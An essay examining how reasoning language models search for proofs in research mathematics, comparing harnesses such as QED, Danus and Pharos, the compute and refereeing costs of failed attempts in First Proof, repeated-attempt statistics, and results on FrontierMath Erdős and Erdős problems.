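*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) is mainly about repetition and gaps in the search. The paper calls a search *systematic* if it makes only legal moves, reaches a solution, and visits only what helps to find a solution or rule out an alternative. A search that fails any of these conditions is *wandering*.

Their mathematical model shows why wandering can go unnoticed on easy problems. Picture the search as a tree of depth $d$ with $m$ solutions among its endpoints. At each fork, the model keeps sight of the branch it needs with probability $q$. If the solutions are independent of each other, the chance of finding at least one is

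$$1 - \left(1 - q^{\,d-1}\right)^m .$$

With $q = 0.9$ and ten solutions, the model almost always succeeds at depth 5. It succeeds 77% of the time at depth 20 and only 6% at depth 50. A test made up of shallow problems with many solutions would not reveal this decline.

For an experiment, they asked six models to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items (for AAB these are AAB, ABA and BAA). The share of orderings that a model found fell as the number of orderings grew, and it fell faster for smaller models. It eventually fell for all six, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some of their other examples, from the 24 Game, are plain repetition. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model kept trying $12 + 13 - 8 + 2 = 19$, and another went round the same loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens. (One solution is $8 \times (13 - 12 + 2)$.)

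These failures look like bad organisation. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models lack a list of visited positions and a way to return to the right fork. A short program can list all the orderings, so a model that can write and run code should have no trouble with the task. The experiment also required the models to write their reasoning in a fixed format, which may have hurt their performance.

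Other studies suggest that poor judgement plays a part. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović and Patel, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 tends to return to ways of framing a problem that it has already explored, and that beyond a certain point extra thinking can make its answers worse. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) looked at models trained on the output of larger ones. Their choice of strategy correlated more with irrelevant features of the wording than with the structure of the problem, and changing a single opening word, such as "Okay" to "Let", could greatly change both the length and the accuracy of the answer. Keeping notes would not fix this way of choosing a strategy.

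### What carries over to the models of 2026

The papers by Peng and colleagues and Li and colleagues are both from October 2026, but the models they measured are older and mostly small. They confirm that early abandonment and repetition occur beyond the two models that Wang and colleagues mainly studied, and they cast doubt on the benefit of a simple switching penalty. They don't show how often GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 abandons a good approach. Measuring this requires the full text of a model's reasoning, which companies usually don't release for their best models.

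The evidence on frontier models of 2026 consists of observations and case studies from people who built harnesses around them. An and colleagues tried the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI on research-level proofs while developing their harness QED. The models usually made a plan, but they tended to drop it for an entirely different one at the first difficult step. Over many rounds this became "a random walk through proof space", in which no plan lasted long enough for the models to complete its hard steps. An and colleagues think the models failed to distinguish a mistake in carrying out a plan from a flaw in the plan itself.

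### QED's separation of plan and proof

Unstable plans are one of the seven failures that QED is designed to counter.

| Failure | Countermeasure in QED |
|---|---|
| A model that wrote a proof is too ready to accept it | A separate verifier that sees only the problem and the proof |
| Invented or misquoted sources | The prover quotes each cited theorem in full, and a verifier checks the source |
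| Easy steps in detail, the hardest one skipped | The prover marks the hard original steps and must write them out completely |
| A new plan at every difficulty | One agent plans and another writes the proof |
| A verifier with too many things to check at once | Structure first, then individual steps |
| A changed problem | Word-by-word comparison with the original statement |
| The blind spots of a single model | Several models write proofs in parallel |

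QED has a simple mode, in which a model writes a proof, verifiers criticise it, and the model tries again using their criticism. The model is free to change its whole approach on each attempt. QED also has a planned mode for harder problems.

1. A *decomposer* breaks the theorem into intermediate claims and records which claims depend on which. Each claim must be a precise statement, such as an explicit bound, and not an instruction like "show the function grows slowly". The decomposer also marks the key steps and has to criticise its own plan.
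2. A prover writes a complete proof that follows the plan.
3. A verifier checks the structure of the proof, including its citations and whether it follows the plan. If the proof passes, another verifier checks it step by step.
4. If the proof fails at either stage, a *regulator* reads the reports and decides what went wrong.

The regulator has three responses. If the plan is sound but the proof contains errors, the prover redoes the proof with the same plan. If the plan has gaps, the decomposer revises it before the prover tries again. If the whole approach is flawed, the decomposer starts over, given the failed plans and the reasons they failed. Each response has a limit, for example three proofs for each version of a plan and three plans in total, so the system can't pursue one approach indefinitely.

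The regulator supplies the judgement that An and colleagues found missing, but it is also a language model. In each of the two runs described next, the same model filled every role. If the planning made those runs succeed, then the model could distinguish a bad proof from a bad plan when that was its only task, and the drifting would come mostly from how the work is organised.

### Ten single attempts and two planned ones

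Both test problems concern a "lamplighter", a random walker who switches lamps on and off along the way. In one, the walker moves on an infinite branching tree, and the task is to find how quickly the chance of being back at the start with every lamp off shrinks as the walk gets longer. In the other, two walks on a line start two places apart, and the task is to find how quickly they become hard to distinguish. Each proof requires matching upper and lower bounds.

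An and colleagues gave each of the two problems to GPT-5.5 Pro five times, and all ten attempts left out essential steps of the proof. QED's simple mode also failed on both problems. It kept changing its overall strategy, and its manuscripts never exceeded ten pages. QED's planned mode solved both, with proofs of 20 and 15 pages that an expert accepted.

They also removed other parts of QED one at a time. Without the rule about marking hard steps, the prover worked out the easier lower bound and left the upper bound as a sketch. Without the required format for citations, it misstated a theorem in some attempts. Without a check of the sources, it based a key step on a theorem found only in unpublished research notes.

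Two cases prove little in general, and An and colleagues chose these two because QED had already solved them, so the planned mode was certain to do at least as well in the comparison. They also didn't hold the amount of computation equal. The two planned runs cost about $1,000 and $200, presumably far more than five questions in a chat window. Planning isn't always necessary. Of QED's five successful projects, one used only the simple mode and another used it for part of the work.

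On the tree problem, QED discarded its first plan and succeeded with a new one, so changing plans was right. On the line problem, it kept the same basic plan but revised it, and went through five versions of the proof. QED stayed with its first plan in ten of the 13 planned runs listed for the successful projects. Most of the work in these runs was therefore repair, which a model can't do if it drops its plan at the first difficulty. But the list leaves out the projects that failed, where QED may have used up its budget repairing plans that couldn't work.

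### Keeping a record of the search

QED stores its failed plans and shows them to the decomposer. The three harnesses Liu describes keep a fuller record of what has been tried, and each was designed to address the limits of the one before.

Rethlas's verifier starts afresh with every draft, but the agent that writes the proofs keeps its context between rounds, including its dead ends. It also saves searchable notes under headings such as "counterexamples" and "failed paths". It can send competing plans to several subagents, which share the difficulties they encounter. If every plan fails, Rethlas looks for the obstacle they have in common and designs the next plans around it. It also blocks literature searches in every other round to balance independent reasoning with the use of published work.

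Rethlas still pursues one main hypothesis at a time and keeps everything in a single document, which the writer rereads in every round. Two agents can't safely edit that document at once. Danus replaces it with a *fact graph*, a network of proved statements linked to the statements they depend on. A main agent plans the routes and hands out small problems to three to nine workers, but does no mathematics itself. Once the verifier accepts a worker's proof, all the workers can use the result without reading the proof. If a fact turns out to be wrong, Danus removes it and everything built on it.

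Danus stores dead ends, plans and examples in a separate shared memory and doesn't treat anything there as established. A remark like "this approach can't work" is often only a guess, and if every worker treated it as fact, one bad judgement would stop the whole group from trying a good approach. Each worker also has private notes. Danus also restricts what each agent can do by limiting its tools. The main agent, for instance, has no tool for adding facts to the graph, however confident it is that a plan is working.

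In May 2026 Liu and collaborators tested these designs on a problem about matroids whose solution a colleague had found but not yet posted. GPT-5.5 Pro on its own made no progress and produced no plan. Three runs of Rethlas produced drafts, but its verifier rejected them all. Danus, using GPT-5.5 with occasional advice from GPT-5.5 Pro, solved the problem in about five days, though only about a sixth of the facts it proved were needed.

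The Rethlas logs show that the system confused closely related notions, such as the integral and rational versions of the same theory. Danus, which organised much the same models differently, got past these confusions, even though they look like a lack of mathematical ability. Liu concludes that longer and more careful work can overcome them. But Danus also used far more computation than the other attempts, so its success can't be attributed to its design alone.

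Pharos keeps the fact graph, the workers and the verifier, and adds a *route board*, a live list of strategies with the status of each, the evidence for it and the obstacles to it. The main agent tries techniques from the literature before inventing new ones, and each worker sees only the briefing for its own route. Liu's reason is that a model with several lines of work in one context loses track of which one it is pursuing.

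When Pharos solved the algebraic geometry problem that guided attempts with GPT-6 Astra Pro had failed to solve, its board held seven routes, divided into 30 smaller ones. The final proof joined two of the seven through a new connecting route. A route that doesn't lead to a proof on its own may still supply part of one, and a system that deletes failed routes would lose those parts.

### Which aids stronger models still need

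Liu expects stronger models to make some parts of a harness unnecessary, including step-by-step instructions for routine habits, such as trying a simple case first, and tricks for finding relevant notes. Parts that structure the work or limit what each agent has to read don't obviously depend on how strong the model is. Liu includes separate roles and a limited context for each agent among these parts.

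The change from Danus to Pharos, which removed the outside adviser and gave workers longer tasks, fits that expectation. Liu reports that Danus limits stronger models. But the developers also replaced the main agent's periodic summaries with the more elaborate route board. If bad judgement were the main reason for unproductive search, a much stronger model should have needed less help keeping track of its strategies. The developers gave it more, which suggests that organisation remains a bottleneck even for GPT-6 Astra. However, this is only evidence of what experienced builders believe, because Liu compares whole systems, not Pharos with and without its board.

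Liu gives mathematicians similar advice. An ordinary coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code is enough for a problem that looks solvable. Rethlas suits problems whose solution may have a simple logical structure, and Pharos suits those that need many lemmas. Danus may still be the better choice for GPT-5.5 and open models.

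## What failed attempts cost

Harnesses like Danus and Pharos can run for hours or days on one problem, and most of what they prove never reaches the final proof. The extra compute might produce solutions that a single prompt would miss, or only longer failed attempts. The best public evidence comes from the second batch of First Proof, because Abouzaid and colleagues published what each system spent on each problem.

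### The bill for ten problems

The amounts below are in dollars. A tick marks an answer that passed.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Definable symmetries | 49 ✓ | 189 ✓ | 13 ✓ | 142 |
| 2. Möbius bands | 86 ✓ | 562 ✓ | 12 ✓ | 85 |
| 3. Weighted coins | 712 ✓ | 637 | 16 | 80 |
| 4. Maps between boxes | 951 | 208 | 10 | 79 |
| 5. Invariant measures | 313 ✓ | 642 | 11 | 61 |
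| 6. Lattices | no answer | 218 ✓ | 11 ✓ | 72 |
| 7. Topology | 44 ✓ | 480 ✓ | 13 ✓ | 115 ✓ |
| 8. Matroids | 321 | 757 | 14 | 198 |
| 9. Combinatorics | 36 ✓ | 516 ✓ | 8 ✓ | 81 |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | 673 | 589 | 8 | 100 |
| Total | 3,186 | 4,799 | 117 | 1,014 |
| Problems passed | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Cost per pass | 531 | 960 | 23 | 1,014 |
| Share spent on problems not passed | 61% | 59% | 50% | 89% |

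The cost per pass is the total a system spent, including on failed attempts, divided by the number of answers that passed. *Numina Fuse* (2026), which describes a tool for translating mathematics into Lean, compares models in the same way, by their cost per solved lemma. This cost varied more than tenfold among models of similar accuracy, so the tool uses cheap models to search for proofs and an expensive model to direct the cheap ones.

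The UCLA harness runs on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and cost 41 times as much as that model on its own, yet both passed the same five problems. The editors rated one of the harness's five passing answers essentially flawless, compared with two of the plain model's. Each system had only one attempt at each problem, so the harness may have been unlucky, but this run gives no evidence that the extra spending improved the results.

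About 93% of ProofCouncil's bill went on the five problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed. ProofCouncil passed two of these, the weighted coins and the invariant measures, which no other system passed. The four problems that both systems passed cost it only $215 in total. Across the nine problems that both systems answered, ProofCouncil spent about $3,080 more than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and got two more passes, so each extra pass cost about $1,540. Its average of $531 per pass is lower because it includes the four cheap passes.

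The amount ProofCouncil spent on a problem was also a rough indicator of whether its answer would pass. All four answers that cost less than $90 each passed, but only two of the other five, which cost more than $300 each, did. This is presumably because the harness keeps revising a draft as long as its critic finds faults. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro spent between $8 and $16 on every problem, whether it succeeded or not, so its spending didn't indicate the quality of the answer.

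Momus achieved the least, despite producing 78 million tokens of output, about four times as many as either of the other harnesses and 167 times as many as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. But it used a different model, and a fault corrupted some of its calls, so its result can't show that long output does harm.

Momus's costs are estimates from Google's list prices, because its logs recorded only tokens. ProofCouncil has no answer or recorded cost for the sixth problem because errors on OpenAI's servers outlasted the harness's time limit. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to that problem came from a separate retry. Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have produced a flawless answer, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem. First Proof's October announcement seems to give ProofCouncil credit for the sixth problem, because it describes ProofCouncil's nine correct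 answers in the third batch as two more than in the second.

Costs fell sharply between June and October. In the third batch, ProofCouncil spent about $210 per correct answer, while GPT-6 Astra on its own spent about $5. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra, at an extra cost of about $926 each. Humanize spent about $2,000 and solved nothing, so a large budget did not make up for a weaker model. First Proof warns that access to compute may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

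### Trying again

The simplest way to spend more is to run the same model again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and costs $c$, a success takes $1/p$ attempts on average and has an expected cost of $c/p$. A cheap model that rarely succeeds can therefore cost less per success than an expensive model that succeeds more often.

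ProofCouncil's June budget would have paid for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to attempt the whole set 27 times. If the model solves a problem one time in twelve, 27 attempts would include a correct proof about 90% of the time. First Proof gave each system a single attempt, so its results can't show whether the two extra solutions came from ProofCouncil's design or whether spending the same money on repeated attempts would also have produced them. But someone would then have had to sort through 27 proofs of each problem.

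The formula can overestimate the chance of success when $p$ is an average over different problems. Suppose a model solves half of all problems with probability 0.2 per attempt and can never solve the other half. Its average success rate is 0.1, so the formula predicts an 88% chance of success after 20 attempts. But the model would solve only about 49% of the problems, because more attempts don't help with the half it can't solve.

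Success rates can vary widely between problems. *h1* (2026), a study of automated proving in Lean, ran GPT-5.5 eight times on each of two problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest. Lean-based checks accepted seven proofs of one problem and one proof of the other, an average success rate of one half. At that rate, eight attempts would almost never all fail. But if the true rate on the harder problem is one in eight, all eight would fail about a third of the time.

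The sixteen runs cost $7,939. *h1* estimates that they would have cost $5,839, or 26% less, if all eight runs on a problem had stopped as soon as the cheapest successful one finished. Stopping at that point is possible only because a program can identify a correct proof as soon as it appears.

A reliable check also makes it safe to try a cheap model first. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), which concerns proofs about software, GPT-6 Luna attempted 1,325 theorems and Claude Opus 5.5 attempted only those that Luna failed to prove. The recorded cost was $643, 64% less than the $1,792 for Opus alone, though the true saving is somewhat smaller because some of Luna's sessions left no record of their cost. Luna's failures added about 9% to the cost of the theorems that Opus had to finish, but its successes saved far more. Proofs took longer with both models, with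 a median of 32 minutes instead of three.

The same study gives some evidence that a longer effort by one model can be worthwhile. Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest Claude model, proved ten of the most expensive theorems at its maximum effort setting, for about the same total as Luna and Opus had cost on those ten. But it had only one attempt at each theorem per effort setting, and the theorems concern programs, not research mathematics.

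### Eleven runs at one problem

In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Bartosz Naskręcki uses reports from Epoch AI to analyse eleven runs by one unnamed frontier model at a problem he had contributed to Tier 4 of FrontierMath. Only one run succeeded, which is easy to check because the answer is a single large integer.

If $p$ is 1/11, eleven runs will include at least one correct run about 65% of the time, and it takes 25 runs to reach 90%. But one success in eleven runs is consistent with a $p$ of anything from about 0.2% to 41%, so the number of runs needed for a 90% chance could be anywhere from five to a thousand.

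The official solution has seven steps. Every run got at least partway through the first two, which identify a simpler structure in the problem and compute a key quantity. Three runs then entirely missed the third step, which is to recognise that the objects belong to a special class. Nine runs missed the last step, which uses a symmetry to simplify the final calculation, and only the correct run completed it.

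The ten wrong answers took three forms:

- Five runs submitted a program that was wrong.
- Three runs guessed by extrapolating from small cases, and their guesses were all between 6.4% and 6.8% too high.
- Two runs answered zero. One part of the answer does vanish, and they concluded from this that no objects met the conditions.

The clustering of the guesses suggests that the runs shared a mistake, which repetition alone would not remove. Taking the most frequent answer, a common way to combine runs, would have favored zero, which appeared twice, over the correct answer, which appeared once. Stated confidence did not help identify the correct run either, because its output described the answer as "our best guess".

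Each run used at least about 100,000 reasoning tokens, the first 20–30% of them on the same three preliminary steps. The runs shared no memory, so ten of the eleven repeated work that another had done, and this repetition used as many tokens as two or three whole runs. The six runs that submitted a program then used 30–40% of their tokens to develop it, while the others used 25–30% deliberating and expressing doubt.

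Naskręcki scored each run from 0 to 7 for the steps it found. The six runs in which the model wrote programs averaged 4.0, and the other five averaged 1.0. Naskręcki's analysis, generated with Claude Code, gives 3.4 for the runs with programs, but that figure leaves out the correct run. Several scores are also lower than the analysis's own table of steps implies. Naskręcki concludes that writing code forces a model to reason more concretely. It could also be that a model writes programs once it has worked out the structure of the problem.

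### Waste and exploration

Danus proved 3,157 facts about matroids, of which the final proof needed 499, or 16%, according to Liu. Pharos proved 273 facts for its algebraic geometry problem and used four of them, or 1.5%. These percentages aren't a fair comparison of efficiency, because a Pharos fact typically took one to two hours of work and a Danus fact about ten minutes. The work on unused facts also wasn't necessarily useless.

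*Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026; the first author is Jihao Liu, not the Shurui Liu who wrote the *Notes*) describes some of the unused facts. Many are conditional results, which would have mattered if their assumptions had held. Others form a second, independent derivation of one of the main bounds, which the proof doesn't need but which gives some reassurance that the bound is right. Danus also assigns some workers to prove a statement and others to refute it. The statement can't be both true and false, so at least one side must fail, and nobody can say in advance which.

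Counting the facts a proof cites therefore misses part of what exploration provides. A counterexample that rules out a tempting lemma may save days of work, but the final proof need not mention it. Danus is designed to learn from such failures. When asking its outside adviser for help, the main agent must label each stalled line of work either as a failure of the method, which leaves the statement open, or as evidence that the statement is false.

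One reasonable test of waste is whether the person running the system would have skipped the work given what was known at the time. By that test, some work was plainly wasted: Momus's corrupted calls, the preliminary steps that Naskręcki's runs kept repeating, and the runs in *h1* that continued after another had succeeded. A route that looked viable but turned out to be a dead end does not count as waste. An outsider needs the logs to apply the test, because the final proof doesn't show what was known when each route was chosen.

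ProofCouncil spent 61% of its money on problems it didn't pass. Its most expensive answer, on maps between boxes, cost $951 and was rejected, though it went beyond the existing literature. The editors asked for major revisions to its $673 answer on von Neumann algebras, and one referee thought an expert could repair it in two days to a week. The referees debated whether its $321 answer on matroids deserved rejection or major revisions. None of the three answers is a proof, but each could save an expert some work.

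Whether failed attempts are worth their cost also depends on the alternative. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy worked on the conjecture behind the lattice problem for four to five months in total, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's essentially flawless solution to the problem cost $11. The comparison is unfair to the mathematicians, who also had to discover which statement to prove, but it shows why someone might accept many failures at that price. The purpose of a run matters too. Pharos's four useful facts went into a paper by Guo and Xie (2026), *Constructing Rational Curves via Jets on Projective Varieties with Non-Nef Canonical Bundle*, which gives a new proof of a known theorem. Someone who only wanted to know whether the theorem was true would have gained nothing from the run.

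Companies seldom publish enough to show what failed attempts cost. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Terence Tao's complaint that announcements often leave out the number of attempts and the compute used. OpenAI's October release is typical. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of its 372 results took $100 to $1,000 of compute. If each of the roughly 4,000 problems cost the same to attempt, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. That is many times the cost of a successful attempt, and the true figure could be higher if the model worked longer on the problems it failed to solve. Failed attempts often cost more because a system can stop once it succeeds but may otherwise run until its budget is gone, as in FrontierMath Erdős.

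### The readers' time

These figures exclude the time people spend reading the answers. After the first batch of First Proof, Daniel Litt told Scientific American that the models had solved perhaps eight of the ten problems but had also "produced thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". A wrong proof may take as long to read as a correct one, or longer if a crucial mistake is deep inside a tedious calculation.

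For the second batch, the thirty referees met for two days to grade the 39 answers. If all of them worked both days, the grading took 60 days of expert time, or about a day and a half per answer. Only 17 passed, so more than half of that time probably went to the 22 that failed. The compute for all four systems cost $9,116, so the referees' time was worth more than the compute if a day of their time is worth more than about $150.

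Including refereeing time narrows the cost gap between cheap and expensive systems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro needed about 3.1 days of refereeing for each answer that passed, while ProofCouncil needed about 2.3. If refereeing cost $660 a day, the two systems would cost the same per usable proof. At higher rates ProofCouncil would be cheaper, despite spending 27 times as much on compute. This calculation assumes that every answer takes equally long to read, which isn't quite true. Failures that are nearly right may take the longest. The referees could dismiss an answer built on an invented theorem fairly quickly, but they spent a long time working out whether the missing step in ProofCouncil's matroid proof could be filled in.

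A system that leaves a problem blank saves referees work. Based on counts from Jiang and colleagues for the third batch, referees read an average of 1.7 answers for each correct proof from Siege and 2.5 for each one from MerLean, which solved one more problem. They read ten answers from Humanize and found no correct proof.

Outside an organised test, the person who runs the model usually pays for the compute, while other people spend time reading the output. Liu says that verification "has become the expensive step" and asks mathematicians not to produce piles of AI work in areas they don't understand. OpenAI's October release consisted of 722 manuscripts, about half of them unverified. Refereeing the unverified half would take around 550 days of expert time at the rate of the second batch, which had answers of at most twelve pages.

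## How failure depends on the difficulty of the problem

People could avoid much of this waste if they knew beforehand which problems a model has a chance of solving. That depends on a problem's *tractability*, or how far it is within reach of known methods and the model's ability. The usual signs of difficulty are how long people have worked on a problem, how famous it is, and how far it is from known results. These signs often conflict. Distance from known results seems to predict a model's success best, but it is hard to judge until somebody has a proof.

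### Hours of human work

Before the second batch of First Proof, the people who wrote the problems recorded how hard they thought the problems were, and gave a time for seven of the ten.

| Problem | Time people spent, or would need | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Topology | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| Maps between boxes (Guth) | 2 weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Definable symmetries | Several days | 3 of 4 |
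| Von Neumann algebras | 2 to 3 weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| Invariant measures | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattices | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |
| Möbius bands (Schwartz) | About 4 years, off and on, for the original theorem | 3 of 4 |

Problems that took people longer did not have fewer passes. But seven problems are too few to rule out a weak relationship, and the times aren't quite comparable, because some include the work of finding the right statement. The times also depend on what people have read. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, one referee thought an expert who knew the right papers could solve the problem on definable symmetries in a few hours.

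### Schwartz's problem and Guth's

Richard Schwartz's problem was the hardest of the seven, measured by human effort. It is a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that was posed in 1977 and stayed open for almost 50 years. Schwartz predicted that a good graduate student who knew his published proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, and that someone who didn't know it might work on the problem for years.

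Schwartz solves the variant by finding two straight segments across the strip whose images in space lie in one plane, at right angles, without crossing. Plane geometry then implies that the strip is more than $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as it is wide. All three systems that passed adapted the published proof, so none had to discover this idea. The adaptation still took some work, because Schwartz had worded the problem so that no theorem in his paper applied directly. For the second half, ProofCouncil built a band from six triangles in a way that surprised the referees.

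Larry Guth's problem took only a few days of work. An easier version, in which only part of the first box has to map onto the second, already had a solution in every dimension. Guth's main new idea is a way to tell the two versions apart. He removes a rectangle from the second box and all the points that map to it from the first. The remaining regions have extra topological structure, and a quantity computed from that structure constrains the map. Earlier papers had used this kind of quantity in slightly different situations.

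None of the four systems found the most novel idea in Guth's solution. ProofCouncil's answer, 4A, contained some of his other ideas but, as one referee put it, "not the most novel idea in the solution". It ended by reducing the theorem to a complicated inequality, without giving any reason to believe it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a citation instead.

Abouzaid and colleagues observe that across the batch, systems tended to do best on problems structured like published results. The problem on invariant measures is an exception. Earlier work had described one standard route to a proof as apparently out of reach, and the human authors avoided it. ProofCouncil found a different approach and proved a stronger intermediate result than theirs.

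Schwartz could say how far his problem was from a known result because he had written both proofs. Nobody can make that comparison for an open problem, because it has no proof yet.

### What "open" and "famous" say about difficulty

The website that collects Paul Erdős's problems labels each one open or solved. Until recently, "open" often meant only that nobody had found a published solution. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), report that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open, and notable partial progress on ten others.

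Some of these Erdős problems were easy. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently made without knowledge of Erdős's question, answers Problem 1089. Problem 397, which more than one AI system solved, is nearly the same as a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Liu says the Erdős problems that models solved in January 2026 are generally regarded as low-hanging fruit.

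Fame is better evidence that a problem is hard, because many people have tried the obvious approaches. But a famous problem can still have a short proof that everyone missed. The Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962 is that every graph with $n$ points and more than $(k-2)n/2$ edges contains every tree with $k$ points. (This is easy for $k = 3$, because with more than $n/2$ edges, two must share a point, and those two form the only tree on three points.) GPT-6 Astra proved the conjecture in 2026 by counting the same thing in two ways.

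Take all orderings of the points, and in each one mark a later point that is joined to the first. If the graph has $m$ edges, there are $2m(n-1)!$ ways to do this. An inductive argument, which is the hard part, shows that if the graph lacks some tree with $k$ points, there are at most $(k-2)\,n!$ ways. So

$$2m\,(n-1)! \le (k-2)\,n!, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m \le \frac{(k-2)\,n}{2}.$$

A graph with more edges than that must therefore contain the tree. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant".

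### FrontierMath Erdős

That proof came from extra runs on FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark that Adamczewski and Bloom published in September 2026. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, picked the problems that seemed most interesting and difficult from the 652 then open. He required that a person's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and he set no upper limit on difficulty. The list has 68 conjectures from 65 problems and leans towards his own interests. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so one new idea could conceivably settle several of them.

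Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The harness let the model run code, keep notes and delegate work to subagents. The model had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none.

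One of the two, Problem 126, is about how many primes divide at least one sum of two numbers from a set of $n$ different whole numbers. For 1, 2 and 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that the number of primes grows at least as fast as $\log n$, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. GPT-6 Astra showed that it grows at least as fast as a power of $n$, and its best proof gives $\sqrt{n}$.

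The other, Problem 74, is about colouring the points of a graph so that any two points joined by an edge have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could need infinitely many colours even if every finite piece of it needed only two after a few edges were removed, however slowly the number of edges removed grows with the size of the piece. GPT-6 Astra proved that if this number grows slowly enough, three colours always suffice.

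GPT-6 Astra's other 66 runs all reached $300 without a proof that Lean accepted. They continued past that amount because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, and the harness charged it at the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half as high. One run disproved Problem 1 at a true cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score. The remaining 65 stopped at between $545 and $572 without an accepted proof.

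They also retried the conjectures with the same model, often with larger budgets and different settings. The results below include every attempt.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 (Erdős–Sós) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
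| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unresolved | 0 of 172 | |

The attempts used more than $220,000 of compute. Ten of the 14 successes were on two problems that the model solved every time. The problems therefore varied greatly in difficulty for this model, although one expert had picked them all as hard. The three problems it solved only sometimes also cost more per success.

The model may still be able to solve some of the 56. A problem that it solves one time in three would go unsolved in three attempts about 30% of the time. But there can't be many such problems, because 172 failures in a row suggest an average success rate below about 2%, if the attempts were independent. The one-in-three figures in the table are also probably too high, because a problem has its own row only if some attempt succeeded.

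The benchmark may understate what the models can do. A model might find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes translating the argument into Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks standard results that the argument needs. Models also get no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous open problem, though mathematicians would often accept that as a final answer.

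A better harness may not help much with problems like these. On a related set of open conjectures about whole-number sequences, neither the offline papers nor the more elaborate agent improved accuracy over an agent with minimal tools. The ability explanation predicts this for problems beyond a model's reach. A stronger model might well score higher, and the five models tested do not include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, both of which took part in First Proof in October.

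### Why models score 94% on one FrontierMath and 3% on another

Models had reached 94% on the original FrontierMath by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Progress was fastest on Tier 4, the hardest part. Tier 4 has 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks, and GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on it, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 88% on a revised version of Tier 4. But Claude Fable 5 resolved none of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős.

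The main reason is that somebody has already solved every problem in the original FrontierMath. The benchmark required known answers, so each problem can be solved with methods that at least one person has mastered. Everyone who had tried to prove or disprove the Erdős conjectures had failed, and some may need new ideas.

Another difference is that a model can earn the point in the original test with a correct number or formula, even if it guessed part of the way, but has to produce a complete formal proof in the other.

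A less obvious reason is that models had already solved many of the Erdős problems by August 2026, including the famous unit distance problem, and Bloom chose from what was left. An open problem that GPT-5.5 could solve with little compute would probably have been solved before the test began, so the model's score of zero is partly due to when he chose the problems.

This effect can make a model look worse over time. Suppose a list has 100 open problems, and on each attempt a model has a 50% chance of solving any one of 20 of them and no chance of solving the other 80. On its first pass it solves about ten, a rate of 10%. If the site then removes those ten, the same model will solve about five of the remaining 90 on its next pass, a rate of under 6%.

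### Seven hundred problems and five new results

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) were far less selective in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they gave Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia all 700 Erdős problems then marked as open. Mathematicians checked the answers that Aletheia's own verifier flagged as potentially correct.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
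| Answers that Aletheia's verifier passed | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

Of Aletheia's 63 correct solutions, only 13 addressed the problem Erdős intended. The other 50 solved a different version, often a trivial one. Sometimes the website or Erdős himself had misstated the problem. More often, a technical term had several valid meanings and Aletheia chose the wrong one, because nobody had given it the site's conventions.

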